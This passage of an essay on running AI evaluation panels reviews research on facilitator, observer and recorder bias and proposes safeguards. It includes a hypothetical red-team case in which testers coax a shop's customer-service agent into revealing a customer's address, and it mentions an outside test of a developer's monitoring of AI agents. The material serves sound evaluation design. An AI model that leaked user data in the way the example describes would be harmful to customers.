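They also chose participants carefully. Many workshops left managers out, and some practitioners recommended grouping people of similar rank to limit differences in power. Outside the workshop, Scandinavian agreements on co-determination gave ordinary employees a say in project decisions. Susanne Bødker and two colleagues wanted the workshop's rules strictly enforced so that more people would get time to speak, and acknowledged that this was a paradox in such an egalitarian method.

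A crowdworker facing an engineer from the company that pays for the panel has none of this protection. The Scandinavian example therefore supports letting developers speak only where panelists are secure enough to contradict them. Senior physicians might be secure enough, but novices at a hacker convention probably wouldn't be.

JAD had largely moved away from silent developers by 1992, when Carmel and colleagues reported that many, and perhaps most, practitioners favored a continuing dialogue between users and technical staff. They reprint a consultancy's comparison of two generations of JAD, in which the participants change from "users only" to users and designers. Practitioners may have found that they lost useful knowledge when developers stayed silent, or just that it was awkward to keep colleagues quiet for three days.

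### Which of these go together

The arguments for role separation, better design and better incentives are compatible. An organizer could hire a facilitator who keeps out of the content, have an outsider write the instructions and pay every panelist a flat fee. The views also overlap, since Feffer and colleagues list incentives among the thirteen ways in which red-teaming instructions vary. People who hold these views disagree mostly about which precaution to pay for first.

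The sharper conflict is over whether developers should talk. One compromise is to let them speak at fixed points and on the record. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors in a draft and respond to its conclusions. The responses would be documented so that readers could see what the company objected to and how the auditors dealt with it. A facilitator who announces a change of role before offering information does something similar. The panel gets the information and knows where it came from, but loses some of the back-and-forth that participatory designers valued.

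Requiring independence can also mean losing expertise. Many people who understand the most advanced AI systems own shares in the companies that make them, and Brundage and colleagues fear that excluding them all would leave too few auditors. They would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but let other team members take part if they disclose their holdings.

*Blinding* means withholding facts that would let people favor a result, such as which company made the model under test. It is an alternative to rules that only ask people to be neutral, since someone who can't identify the developer's model can't easily favor it. It is compatible with careful design and fixed pay, but much harder to combine with open discussion, because an engineer who explains how a model works will usually reveal whose it is.

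### What would count against each view

The views disagree on six questions. Each entry in the table is a possible result that would count against the view in its column heading.

| Question | Role separation | Control of the design | Incentives | Open discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does neutrality on content remove a facilitator's influence? | Neutral facilitators sway groups as much as outspoken ones | An outspoken facilitator changes findings more than new instructions do | A neutral facilitator stops paid panelists from leaning toward the developer | Groups judge better when a well-informed facilitator keeps quiet |
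| Does silent presence matter? | Silent developers sway panelists as much as talkative ones | Developers who watch change findings greatly under identical instructions | Developers who watch sway even panelists with nothing to gain | Panels judge just as well when developers say nothing |
| Does control of the record matter? | A separate recorder slants the record as much as a facilitator who takes the notes | Different writers turn one panel's results into very different reports | Writers with no stake slant reports as much as writers with one | Panelists who can object to a draft fail to correct its slant |
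| How large are the effects of instructions? | Instructions change findings far more than anyone's conduct in the session | People report much the same faults under very different instructions | Instructions change findings far more than pay does | Discussion fails to undo the effect of a slanted instruction |
| Does blinding do better? | Blinding removes bias that remains when people only promise neutrality | Blinding removes most of the bias, whoever wrote the questions | Panelists stop leaning once they can't identify the developer's model, though it still pays them | Blinded panels miss nothing that a developer could have told them |
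| Do incentives outweigh all of these? | Panelists with a stake lean just as far when the roles are separate | They lean just as far when an outsider writes the instructions | Panelists with and without a stake report the same faults | Open argument leaves panelists with a stake as lenient as before |

A single result would rarely settle these questions, because most of them are questions of degree. Precautions are especially hard to compare when the evidence comes from different fields. If pay had a large effect on auditors and facilitators had a small effect on a committee, that wouldn't show that pay matters more on an AI panel, where both the pay and the meeting are different.

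On AI panels, some of the questions would also take much less work to answer than others. Raters usually work alone, so an organizer can randomly give them different instructions, or hide the model's name from half of them, and compare the results. Testing the effect of a facilitator or a silent observer takes many groups, because everyone in a room hears the same facilitator and sees the same observer.

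## Whether a facilitator who adds no content still steers the group

JAD facilitators were supposed to add no content, but they still did much of the talking. Carmel, George and Nunamaker (1992), in *Supporting Joint Application Development (JAD) with Electronic Meeting Systems*, studied eleven workshops at six organizations and noted at frequent, fixed intervals who was speaking. Five were traditional workshops without meeting software, and four of those yielded usable figures.

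| Traditional session | Users present | Facilitators' share of time | Users' share | Technical staff's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City government, first session | 3 | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| City government, second session | 3 | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| School district | 10 | 36% | 64% | 0% |
| Aerospace company | 2 | 31% | 38% | 31% |

On average, facilitators spoke for about 45% of the time, as long as all the users combined. In the school district's session, each of the ten users spoke for roughly 6% of the time.

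A facilitator must explain exercises, ask questions and read lists back, all of which can be done without adding content, and the figures don't distinguish this talk from opinions. The researchers also chose the sessions for convenience, none of their findings reached statistical significance, and IBM paid for the work.

The same study compares JAD facilitators with people who ran meetings on GroupSystems, University of Arizona software that lets participants type their ideas at separate computers. The JAD facilitator intervenes in conversations, controls them and "has stake in outcome", while the GroupSystems facilitator has almost no stake. A stake is surprising in a role that is supposed to be neutral, and it probably comes from spending days on preparation and being responsible for the follow-up. Such a facilitator wants a finished specification but may not mind which screen layout the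 clerks prefer. On an AI panel, however, wanting a finished product could lead a facilitator to hurry raters into agreement when the accurate finding is that they disagree.

The electronic sessions suggest what happens when the facilitator does less. In the only one with complete figures, the facilitator spoke for 10% of the time and participants typed for 57%. But only 60% of the time in electronic sessions went to work, compared with 83% in traditional ones, and in three electronic sessions people wandered off to listen to rock music, eat or argue about politics outside. Two electronic groups settled almost none of their disagreements, so the principal analysts settled them afterward. In those two groups, the influence the facilitator gave up seems to have gone to the analysts rather than the users.

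### How someone without an opinion can change a result

Griffith, Fuller and Northcraft (1998), in *Facilitator Influence in Group Support Systems*, see a paradox in facilitation, because the influence needed to facilitate a group also changes what the group decides. They say facilitators may bias a group without meaning to, or may have agendas of their own, so strict impartiality may be too much to expect. They suggest that facilitators acknowledge their influence and that the profession train them and set standards.

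Suppose eight physicians meet to decide whether a chatbot's answer about chest pain is safe. Five think it is and three think it isn't. The facilitator never expresses a view, but decides whom to call on and when to close the topic. If a senior cardiologist who likes the answer goes first, a junior doctor with doubts may not mention them. Closing the topic after a run of favorable comments leaves the group with a different impression than closing it after an unanswered objection.

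Restating a point gives the facilitator even more influence. "The answer could mention an ambulance sooner" and "the answer delays emergency care" might both be fair summaries of what one physician said, but only the second sounds like a safety failure. Somebody also has to choose how to settle the disagreement. The JAD methods that Carmel and colleagues list include consensus, a vote, a ruling by an executive and special techniques for breaking an impasse. A vote among the physicians would produce a finding of five to three, whereas pressing them for consensus might produce "safe, with minor reservations".

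JAD's rule permits all of this, but it is less clear how much of it is steering, because that depends on what the panelists would otherwise have reported. A facilitator who interrupts a bully changes the result of the argument, but may bring it closer to what the eight physicians would have written down separately. Those separate judgments are probably the better standard of comparison for a panel of raters, and they are easy to collect before the meeting starts.

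### Better meetings, but not clearly better results

If facilitation changes decisions as much as the paradox implies, groups with a facilitator should produce different work from groups without one. Anson, Bostrom and Wynne (1995), in *An Experiment Assessing Group Support System and Facilitator Effects on Meeting Outcomes*, tested this with 48 groups. Some had a human facilitator, some meeting software, some both and some neither. Each group designed a production strategy and then carried it out.

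Groups with a facilitator worked together better and felt more cohesive, but did not perform significantly better. That result is only weak evidence that facilitators had little influence on the substance. If half the groups had a facilitator, a study of this size would reliably detect only a large difference in performance, of about 0.8 standard deviations. Performance is also the wrong measure of steering, because two groups can choose opposite strategies and do equally well. Similarly, two panels can reach opposite verdicts on a chatbot after equally careful discussions.

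The quality of the facilitators also mattered in this experiment, so the effect of having a facilitator depends partly on who does the job. An organizer who hires one good facilitator for a single panel learns little about what another facilitator would do.

*Meeting Facilitation* (Miranda and Bostrom, 1999) came closer to testing JAD's rule by looking separately at process and content facilitation. Process facilitation improved the way groups worked, as measured by factors such as participation and conflict, while content facilitation made it worse. This is fairly direct support for keeping facilitators out of the content. However, groups that worked together better were more satisfied but did not make better decisions.

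Participants' satisfaction is therefore a poor check on a facilitator. Users in Carmel and colleagues' survey rated facilitation above 4 out of 5 in both kinds of session. Panelists asked afterward will probably say the facilitator did a good job, whether or not the panel's findings are accurate.

### Moderators who take sides

The best evidence for JAD's rule comes from a 2007 experiment at Yale that compared neutral moderators with ones who took sides (Spada and Vreeland 2010, *Participatory Decision Making*). In it, 107 students in a politics course voted on their own writing and exam requirements. The votes were binding, and the students didn't know they were in an experiment. Before each vote they discussed the options for 15 minutes in groups of about five, each with a graduate student as moderator.

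The researchers randomly assigned the moderator of each discussion to be neutral or to back one of the two options. They made each assignment separately, so a moderator could be neutral in one discussion and take sides in the next, which helps separate the effect of taking sides from the effect of a moderator's personality. Moderators who took sides read three short scripted statements, at the beginning, middle and end, and could nod or shake their heads, but could do nothing else to persuade anyone. Neutral moderators read three statements that expressed no preference.

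| What the moderator did | Votes | Changes of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Backed the option the student already preferred | 58 | 0 (0%) |
| Stayed neutral | 90 | 15 (17%) |
| Backed an option the student did not yet prefer | 66 | 25 (38%) |

In *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013), 17% of students with neutral moderators chose to write one long final paper and one short paper rather than three short ones. When the moderator backed the long paper, the share was about 20 points higher. Support for a cumulative final exam rose from 6% to about 26%. These are large effects, given that the moderators only made three statements and nodded. The moderators had no power over the students' grades, felt paralyzed by the script and doubted that they had much influence.

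The majorities in both votes were so large that the moderators changed neither result. On an AI panel, a shift of that size could matter even if it didn't change the ranking of models, because organizers often publish a failure rate as well as a winner. The large majorities also limit what the experiment can show about moderators who backed the more popular option, since few students were left to persuade.

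The moderators combined an endorsement with an argument, and the experiment can't show which influenced the students. Some students may have heard a good point about exams that nobody else in the group would have made. If so, the result fits the participatory designers' case for letting informed people talk almost as well as it fits the case for silence. It is harder to defend the moderators' head-shaking as a way of informing students.

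It is also unclear what effect the neutral moderators had, because there were no groups without a moderator for comparison. Students in the neutrally moderated groups changed their minds 17% of the time. Spada and Vreeland cite a 2005 experiment by John Fulwider in which people were more likely to change their opinions when a moderator was present. Neutral moderators may therefore have some effect, perhaps just by getting people to listen to each other.

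A panel evaluating AI might be easier to sway than these students, who understood their options and cared about them. A facilitator from the developer would also have more authority than a graduate student from another section of the course. In a laboratory experiment by Park (2012), which Spada and Vreeland also cite, moderators whom participants saw as more expert were more persuasive. But course requirements are largely a matter of taste, and a physician who knows a dose is lethal has a better reason to resist a facilitator than a student choosing between two kinds of homework.

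### Leaders in São Tomé, facilitators in Tanzania

Studies of two national consultations on oil and gas money reached nearly opposite conclusions about the people who led the discussions. In São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off West Africa, citizens met in groups to discuss the country's economic priorities. The organizers had assigned leaders to groups at random, which allowed Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) to estimate the leaders' influence in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*. Differences between leaders accounted for over a third of the variation in the groups' answers, and the answers tended to match the leaders' own preferences.

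The figure of a third is an R-squared, the share of variation that a statistical model accounts for, and it can be large by chance when there are many leaders and few groups. For example, if ten leaders each ran two groups and had no influence at all, knowing who led each group would still account for 9/19 of the variation between groups on average, or 47%. So a third is strong evidence of leaders' influence only if it is well above what chance would produce with the actual number of leaders and groups. Humphreys and colleagues have posted a note on how to interpret their R-squared, along with a confidence interval for it.

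Chance of this kind is less likely to explain why groups' answers matched their leaders' preferences. But the organizers randomized the leaders, not their opinions. If older officials tended to favor roads and to dominate discussions, the match might reflect their age or rank as well as their views. The researchers also recorded the leaders' preferences a week after the meetings, so the groups could have influenced those preferences. Spada and Vreeland think this is unlikely to explain the result, because the leaders would have to be both very influential and very easily influenced.

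The Tanzanian organizers knew about this result and designed their event to avoid repeating it. *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) describes the event, which brought 370 randomly chosen citizens to Dar es Salaam for two days in April 2015 to discuss how to use the revenue from newly discovered natural gas. The citizens met in 25 random groups of about 15. Facilitators were to keep their own opinions to themselves and encourage people to speak. The groups didn't vote or try to agree; interviewers phoned each person in the following weeks to ask for their views.

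Facilitators' prior opinions made almost no difference to these answers. When a facilitator was one point more favorable to a policy, participants ended up 0.023 points more favorable, with a standard error of 0.026. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.07. By comparison, the information and discussion together raised support for exporting gas by 0.27 standard deviations and reduced support for paying out the revenue in cash by 0.29. In the published version, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2022) concluded that there was no evidence of facilitators' influence. The test was not fully independent, because team member James Fishkin holds the trademark on Deliberative Polling, the method they used.

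One result doesn't fully fit this conclusion. Facilitators and independent note-takers each described the tone of the discussions, and one set of descriptions leaned significantly away from the facilitator's prior view. The text of the 2020 paper reports no relationship between the descriptions and that view, and its table and text disagree about which group wrote the set that leaned. If it was the facilitators, they may have been trying too hard to look fair. Either way, the lean affected only the descriptions, because the study's main results came from the participants.

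There are several plausible reasons why leaders mattered in São Tomé and not in Tanzania:

- **What people were asked to produce.** The São Tomé study analyzed the groups' answers, while the Tanzanians answered for themselves, in private, weeks later. A group answer gives the leader more opportunities, since participants may hold back in front of the leader, or the leader may misreport what they said. Neither would affect a private phone call much.
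- **Who led.** São Tomé's leaders were public officials and prominent people from civil society. Tanzania's facilitators had training and supervision, and instructions to stay mostly passive.
- **What the researchers could measure.** Some leaders in São Tomé ran several groups, so the researchers could estimate each leader's total influence. In Tanzania each facilitator led only one session per topic, which made this impossible. The researchers could test whether people moved toward the facilitator's opinion, but a facilitator can also change a result in a direction unrelated to that opinion, for example by cutting off a discussion before an important objection comes up.

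The Tanzanian team checked for differences between groups and found none that were statistically significant. With only 25 groups at a time, it could easily have missed moderate differences.

Rating panels, which collect private scores, usually resemble the Tanzanian event. A red team that meets and writes a joint list of the worst failures is closer to the São Tomé one. If the two events differed mainly because of what people produced, an organizer can considerably reduce a facilitator's influence by collecting private scores, even if the panelists discuss the answers first. The two consultations differed in too many other ways to establish this, but collecting private scores is a precaution that takes little effort.

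### Replacing the moderator with software

A Finnish experiment ran some groups without human moderators. *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, reports that the organizers randomly assigned 671 people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on an online platform that moderated automatically. Everyone discussed the same four citizens' proposals, on drugs and fuel prices, in groups of about ten, with the same kind of briefing material and the chance to question experts.

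Opinions moved in the same direction in all three settings. Lovio's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* reports that support for legalizing cannabis rose and support for lifting the excise duty on diesel fell. Herne and Grönlund's *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?* reports slight differences in how far opinions moved, but concludes that the setting did not affect the outcome overall.

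This is good evidence that human moderators did not, on average, push people in a direction that software would not have. It is much weaker evidence about any one moderator. If half the moderators had nudged their groups toward legalization and half had nudged them away, the averages would have looked the same. An AI company that hires one facilitator for one panel has no other facilitators to balance out that person's habits.

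The automated platform is still an attractive option for AI panels that need discussion. As with written instructions, the organizer can publish the platform's turn-taking rules, but a bad rule affects every panel. Using a platform that doesn't belong to the company whose model is under test would also make sense.

### Measuring a facilitator's influence on AI panels

An organizer who runs several panels can measure how much facilitators differ instead of assuming they are neutral. The organizer assigns facilitators to panels at random, shows every panel the same chatbot answers, and has each panelist score the answers privately after the discussion. Without random assignment, the organizer might send the best facilitator to the most difficult panel, and the effect of the panel's difficulty would then look like the facilitator's influence.

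The useful measure here is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of variation in scores that lies between panels rather than between people on the same panel. At 0, scores from the same panel are no more alike than scores from different panels. At 1, everyone on a panel gives the same score, so eight panelists provide no more information than one.

Statisticians convert this into a *design effect*, which is how many times larger the variance of the average score is than it would be if everyone had judged independently. For panels of equal size:

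design effect = 1 + (panelists per panel − 1) × intraclass correlation

With eight panelists per panel and a correlation of 0.10, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.10 = 1.7. Twenty such panels have 160 panelists but provide only as much information as about 94 independent ones (160 / 1.7).

| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Independent panelists that 160 are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.14 | 140 |
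| 0.05 | 1.35 | 119 |
| 0.10 | 1.70 | 94 |
| 0.20 | 2.40 | 67 |

An organizer who treats votes from the same group as independent will publish margins of error that are too small. Spada and Vreeland calculated their 2010 confidence intervals for the Yale experiment this way, even though students in a group heard the same moderator. Their groups averaged about 4.5 students, so a correlation of 0.10 between votes in the same group would give a design effect of 1.35. This would widen the margin of error by about 16%, but the gap between 17% and 38% would remain statistically significant.

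A correlation within panels doesn't by itself show that the facilitator affected the scores, because panelists also influence each other. To separate the two effects, each facilitator has to run more than one panel. Suppose five facilitators run four panels each, and that 4% of the variation in scores lies between facilitators, 6% between panels with the same facilitator, and 90% between individuals. The correlation within a panel is still 0.10. But each panelist's score is now also correlated with the scores of the 24 people on the same facilitator's other panels, which adds 24 × 0.04, or 0.96, to the design effect and raises it to 2.66. The 160 panelists then provide about as much information as 60 independent ones.

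With the same five facilitators, even an unlimited number of panelists would give no more information than 125 independent ones, because five people's habits don't average out well. Ten facilitators with two panels each would be a reasonable compromise. The original 160 panelists would then give as much information as about 79 independent ones, and the organizer could still separate the facilitator's influence from the group's.

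Estimates from so few facilitators will be rough, and chance complicates them as it does the São Tomé figure. With five facilitators and twenty panels, facilitators who had no influence would appear to account for about 21% of the variation between panels' average scores. A simple check is to shuffle the facilitators' names among the panels thousands of times and see how often the resulting share is at least as large as the observed one.

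Comparing panels run by different facilitators would not detect a bias that all the facilitators share. If a developer trained all of them to describe a chatbot's refusals as "cautious" rather than "unhelpful", the panels might agree closely, with almost no variation between facilitators. Private scores collected before the discussion would show whether panelists later moved in the developer's favor, although good arguments from other panelists could also have moved them. To separate the facilitator's influence from that of the other panelists, the organizer would have to let some panels discuss the same answers without a facilitator.

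## Whether observers can watch without influence, and what their silence costs

A developer who attends a panel can affect it by talking, for instance by telling a red-teamer that nobody would really try that attack. JAD's rule that observers stay silent prevents this, but panelists may still behave differently just because they know the developer is watching.

### Fear of being judged

Psychologists call the fear of being judged *evaluation apprehension*. In *Social Facilitation*, Seitchik, Brown and Harkins (2016) describe Cottrell's 1968 argument that people come to expect good or bad consequences whenever they perform in front of others.

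The effect on a panelist would depend on what the panelist fears. A physician who rates a chatbot in front of its engineers may be milder than usual to avoid seeming rude. UXmatters' *The Myth of the One Way Mirror* (2011) gives the opinion, based on experience in product research, that people who sense an observer concentrate on positive responses. A red-teamer who fears looking incompetent may try only attacks that usually work, while one who fears finding nothing may report trivial faults as serious. Panelists could change their behavior in these ways without guessing which result the developer wants.

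The main rival explanation is that being around others affects people even when nobody can judge them. Zajonc proposed in 1965 that the presence of others raises people's arousal, which makes them more likely to give whatever response comes most readily. That response is usually right on easy tasks but wrong on hard ones. If so, a watched red-teamer would fall back on familiar tricks, which the developer may well have blocked already.

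If panelists behave differently because they fear the developer's judgment, the organizer could hide their names from the developer, but if the developer's presence alone affects them, the developer has to leave the room.

### How much an audience matters

Bond and Titus (1983), in *Social facilitation*, combined 241 studies of nearly 24,000 people. In the typical experiment, the presence of others accounted for between 0.3% and 3% of the variance in what the researchers measured. If half the people in an experiment had company, that is a difference of roughly 0.1 to 0.35 standard deviations. Company made people faster at simple tasks, but slower and less accurate at complex ones. Finding a new way to break a chatbot is surely a complex task, so the second result is the relevant one for red-teamers. (A later meta-analysis by van Meurs, Greve and Strauss covers 82 studies, but only of movement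 tasks.)

These effects are small, but the method may have understated them. Seitchik and colleagues repeat Bond and Titus's warning that in 96 of the 241 studies, the experimenter was in the room with the subject who was supposedly alone. In 52 of those, the subject could see the experimenter.

The same flaw complicates Bond and Titus's more surprising finding that the effects had little to do with evaluation apprehension. If the solitary subjects also expected someone to judge their work, comparing them with observed subjects would hide much of the effect of being judged. Guerin's 1986 analysis of over 100 studies found the strongest effects when people felt watched and evaluated, according to *Effects of Perceived Prototype Fidelity in Usability Testing* (Uebelbacher, Sonderegger and Sauer, 2013).

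In 1987, Harkins tried to separate the effect of another person's presence from the effect of expecting to be evaluated. Participants worked either alone or beside someone else, and Harkins led half of them to believe that nobody could evaluate their work. On two simple tasks, presence and the prospect of evaluation each improved performance. A developer who leaves the room but reads the results later would therefore remove the influence of presence but not that of evaluation.

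Most of these experiments measured how well people performed, but a rating panel produces opinions. A 2002 experiment by Thomas and colleagues, which Seitchik and colleagues also describe, is closer to a panel's work. An experimenter tried to make either a very good or a very bad impression and then left, and participants rated the experimenter anonymously. People in a group gave more extreme ratings than people who were alone, with higher marks for the pleasant experimenter and lower marks for the unpleasant one. But the others in the group were doing the same task, so the result applies more to raters who share a room than to raters with a developer sitting behind them.

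Medical researchers have studied a related problem, the *Hawthorne effect*, in which people change their behavior because they know they are in a study. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, found 19 studies designed to measure it, all but one in the health sciences. Twelve found a statistically significant effect of some kind. Across eight studies of people who knew they were being observed or studied, the pooled odds ratio was 1.21 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.41).

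An effect of that size on an AI panel could move the share of borderline answers that raters call harmful from 50% to about 55% or about 45%, because the medical studies don't show which way raters would lean. The estimate is also shaky. The studies differed greatly, and in the five randomized trials that McCambridge and colleagues could pool, the odds ratio was only 1.06 and not statistically significant. They doubt that there is a single Hawthorne effect.

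### Silent developers in a usability test

Uebelbacher and colleagues ran the experiment closest to JAD's third rule. Eighty people looked up tourist information in a guide to Berlin on a mobile phone. Half worked alone, and the other half had a facilitator and two observers in the room. The facilitator introduced the observers as representatives of the company that had developed the guide, but they were actually working for the researchers. They sat silently about two meters behind the participant, almost exactly as JAD prescribes.

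| Measure | Alone | With a facilitator and two silent "developers" |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in heart rate, beats per minute | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| Feeling of being observed, out of 100 | 26.7 | 36.5 |
| Tasks completed | 81% | 79% |
| Usability rating of an "early prototype", out of 100 | 60.0 | 61.0 |
| Usability rating of a "final system", out of 100 | 72.9 | 69.1 |

The observers stressed participants but did not noticeably change their ratings. This is some of the best evidence in favor of silent observers, though it can't rule out a moderate effect. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the observers could have lowered ratings by up to nine points or raised them by up to six. Participants' beliefs about the guide seem to have mattered more. Those who thought it was finished rated it about ten points higher on this scale, although a longer questionnaire showed no significant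 difference.

The experiment also didn't test whether people would criticize the guide aloud in front of its supposed makers, which is where politeness would matter most. The researchers told participants not to talk while they worked, to protect the heart measurements. A red team that discusses a model's failures with the developer sitting behind it would have to criticize the model aloud.

Evidence on performance is mixed. In 2009, Sonderegger and Sauer found that two silent observers made people perform worse, but the 2013 experiment did not replicate this overall. Uebelbacher and colleagues suggest that the earlier observers, all men, may have seemed more threatening than a man and a woman. In *The Audience Effect* (2024), people solved fewer Sudoku puzzles when researchers observed them, and human observers distracted them more than sensors did. Being observed harmed experienced players'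 performance more than novices', contrary to Zajonc's theory, which is a concern for panels of experts.

A drop in performance also skews results in different directions on different panels. The product looks worse than it is when a nervous participant in a usability test can't find the right menu, but better than it is when a nervous red-teamer can't think of a new attack. A developer who watches in silence could therefore benefit from making red-teamers uncomfortable, even without intending to.

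### A chair, a mirror, a video link or a log

Moving the developer out of the room removes some of these influences but not all of them.

| Where the developer is | What panelists notice | What the developer can learn | How influence can still reach the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a chair behind the panelists | A person in the room | What people say aloud, and how they say it | Sighs, note-taking and company itself |
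| Behind a one-way mirror | The mirror and a warning about it | Much the same | Notes to the facilitator |
| On a video link | A camera and a warning about it | What the camera and microphone pick up | Messages to the facilitator |
| Reading logs afterward | Often only a line in the consent form | Every prompt and answer, including abandoned attempts | Panelists' knowledge that the developer will read them |

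UXmatters' *Why Do People Want to Observe User Research?* (2012) recommends keeping observers out of sight and hearing, in another room or connected by web link. It adds that researchers must tell participants about the observers, and that most people get over their initial discomfort if the observation is subtle.

Panelists may still feel watched when observers sit behind a one-way mirror. In a 1999 experiment by Huguet and colleagues, an audience that participants couldn't see affected them much as an attentive one did, while an inattentive audience had no such effect. Other psychologists dispute the explanation. If the result holds, a developer who sits in the corner answering email may disturb a panel less than one behind the mirror.

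Studies of people's opinions are more reassuring. *Software Usability Testing* reports that cameras and a mirror had little effect on how participants rated word-processing software. The equipment interacted with self-consciousness on only three of twelve factors, in no predictable pattern. *Here's looking at you*, a paper on British market research, concludes from research with focus-group participants that moderators' fears about mirrors may be exaggerated. However, people may not know how a mirror affects them.

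The British paper found a bigger problem in how clients without research training behaved behind the mirror. The researcher Gordon told Marketing Week, in *Mirror image* (1997), that ten clients at a moderator's back create "tremendous pressure to put on a performance". The moderator then wants the group to get along quickly and be entertaining. Gordon added that American clients often sent notes in during the session, so they were silent only to the participants. An AI developer behind a mirror could similarly get a facilitator to drop an awkward topic without the panelists knowing why.

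Clients may also observe the same session in several of these ways. Puchta, Potter and Wolff note in *Repeat receipts* that a focus group's clients watch from behind the mirror, then receive a video and a report.

A developer that logs every prompt has a far more complete record than any JAD observer, who heard only what people said aloud and presumably forgot most of it. The log also preserves clumsy first attempts that a clerk in a JAD workshop would have kept private. But those clerks sat near colleagues who knew them, and sometimes near their own managers, while a red-teamer who competes under a pseudonym has much less to fear from the developer's opinion. The most worrying case is a complete log with a real name attached, especially if the panelist hopes to be invited back.

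Panelists often can't tell whether the developer is keeping a log. Evaluators usually reach a commercial model through an interface on the developer's servers, so the developer could in principle observe everything they do, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. Some companies promise certain customers not to retain their data, but an evaluator may not be able to verify this. If a separate contest platform passes the prompts on to the developer, the developer can still log them.

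A developer who sees the logs can unsettle people as JAD's observers could, but unlike them, it can also change the system. For example, a company that sees the test questions could train its model on them. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, tried OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set.

Developers have good uses for the logs. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) explains how the company turns red-teamers' prompts into automated tests that it can repeat cheaply. For its image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate more prompts from the red-teamers' originals. Developers would keep most of this benefit if they received the prompts, without names, after the panel had finished. The organizer could tell panelists this at the start.

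The organizer of a rating panel can also measure how much the developer's attention affects the raters by telling a random half that the developer's engineers will read their ratings with names attached, and the other half that the engineers will see only totals. Reliably detecting a change from 50% to 55% would take about 1,700 independent judgments in each half, which is feasible for a large rating panel but not for a red team of ten.

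### What the panel loses

The consultancy's table that Carmel and colleagues reprint may help explain why many JAD practitioners had stopped requiring observers to stay silent by the early 1990s. Early workshops designed systems for routine transactions, while later ones also designed systems to support managers' decisions. The record-keeper changed too, from a scribe with a word processor to a design analyst with specialized software. More complicated systems probably made it harder to do without technical people's input. The consultancy sold JAD services, so its table may exaggerate how much ordinary practice had changed.

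AI testers have had the same difficulty. After the organization now called METR audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped the auditors find more concerning behavior if they had known more about the auditors' approach. A company has reasons to want a larger part in its own audit, but offering to help find more faults is not obviously self-serving. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get much of this benefit from better access and information, and that independence may be worth keeping even if evaluators have to rediscover what the developer already knows.

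METR's later work at Anthropic shows how much access can matter. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. METR reported that some of the weaknesses found would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should routinely work in developers' offices and question their staff. They also suggest that developers might supervise the evaluators to protect trade secrets, which would again put the evaluators under observation.

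Suppose eight red-teamers spend two days attacking an online shop's customer-service agent. On the first morning, one of them poses as a stranger and gets the agent to reveal a customer's address. A developer watching knows that engineers switched off the login check in the test version, so the agent receives every message marked as coming from the account holder. According to the information it had, the agent was giving a customer their own address.

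If the developer stays silent, other red-teamers will probably find the missing login check too, and by the second evening 12 of the panel's 40 reports might depend on it. The developer will explain this later, when the red-teamers have gone home and readers can't easily tell a correction from an excuse. The panel will also have wasted hours it could have spent on real weaknesses.

If observers answered written questions, a suspicious red-teamer could ask whether the agent can identify the logged-in user. The answer might keep the second day's work from being wasted. But people ask only when they suspect something, and red-teamers count it as a success when an agent gives away addresses, so they may see no reason to ask. The questions would also show the developer what the panel is working on, unless the facilitator passed them on without names or context.

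Holding the question period after the panelists have locked their findings protects those findings best. The developer can explain the login check, and the panel can add a note to the 12 reports without deleting them. But the explanation comes too late to prevent the wasted hours, and the panel may have no time left to check it.

Checking matters because the developer could be wrong. If the organizer turns the login check back on and the red-teamers repeat the 12 attacks, three might still work. Those three would expose real faults that the panel might have ignored after hearing the developer's confident remark on the first morning.

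Combining these arrangements seems better than using any one alone. During the session, the developer would answer factual questions about the test setup in writing, and the facilitator would send each answer to every panelist. The developer could also report an error in the setup without being asked, so that the panel doesn't spend two days testing the wrong thing. The developer would withhold opinions about whether a fault is serious or realistic until the findings were locked. The recorder would keep every question and answer. Chats during breaks, which Rottmann's version of JAD allows observers, would be banned because they leave no record.

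The developer will sometimes have a legitimate reason not to answer, such as protecting a trade secret. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer give evaluators whatever they ask for or tell them its specific reason for refusing. If the developer refused, the panel would then at least know that it might be misreading the setup.

Someone else could answer instead. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who can see the whole evaluation and tell each side what it needs to know. In the shop example, this person could explain the login check without telling the developer who had asked. The developer would have to give up some control over the test, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary.

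## Who writes the record and who decides what is published

A JAD recorder stays out of the discussion, but most people who later use the specification know the discussion only through the recorder's notes. The recorder chooses the words, groups similar remarks and leaves some out, and each choice can change what readers think the group found.

Suppose ten pharmacists review a chatbot's advice on medicines and make 18 criticisms. Four are about doses that were too high, four about the chatbot's failure to ask about kidney disease, four about other drugs it overlooked, and six about answers that were too long. The recorder could accurately list these as four topics, which makes length the most common complaint, or group the first three under "medication safety", which then has twice as many criticisms as length. A recorder who drops the remarks about kidneys as near-duplicates would also hide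 a fault that the developer could have fixed.

### The marker and the wall charts

In the more traditional workshops in Carmel and colleagues' field study, only the facilitator could write on the wall charts, while some other facilitators encouraged users to fill in the charts themselves. The traditional practice fits poorly with the rule that facilitators add no content, because the person running the discussion also chose the words on the charts.

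The main protection was that everyone could read the charts. If a clerk said the office checks a customer's credit before shipping, and the facilitator wrote "check credit after order", the clerk could object while the others still remembered the remark. The group could then agree on the wording before anyone turned it into a specification.

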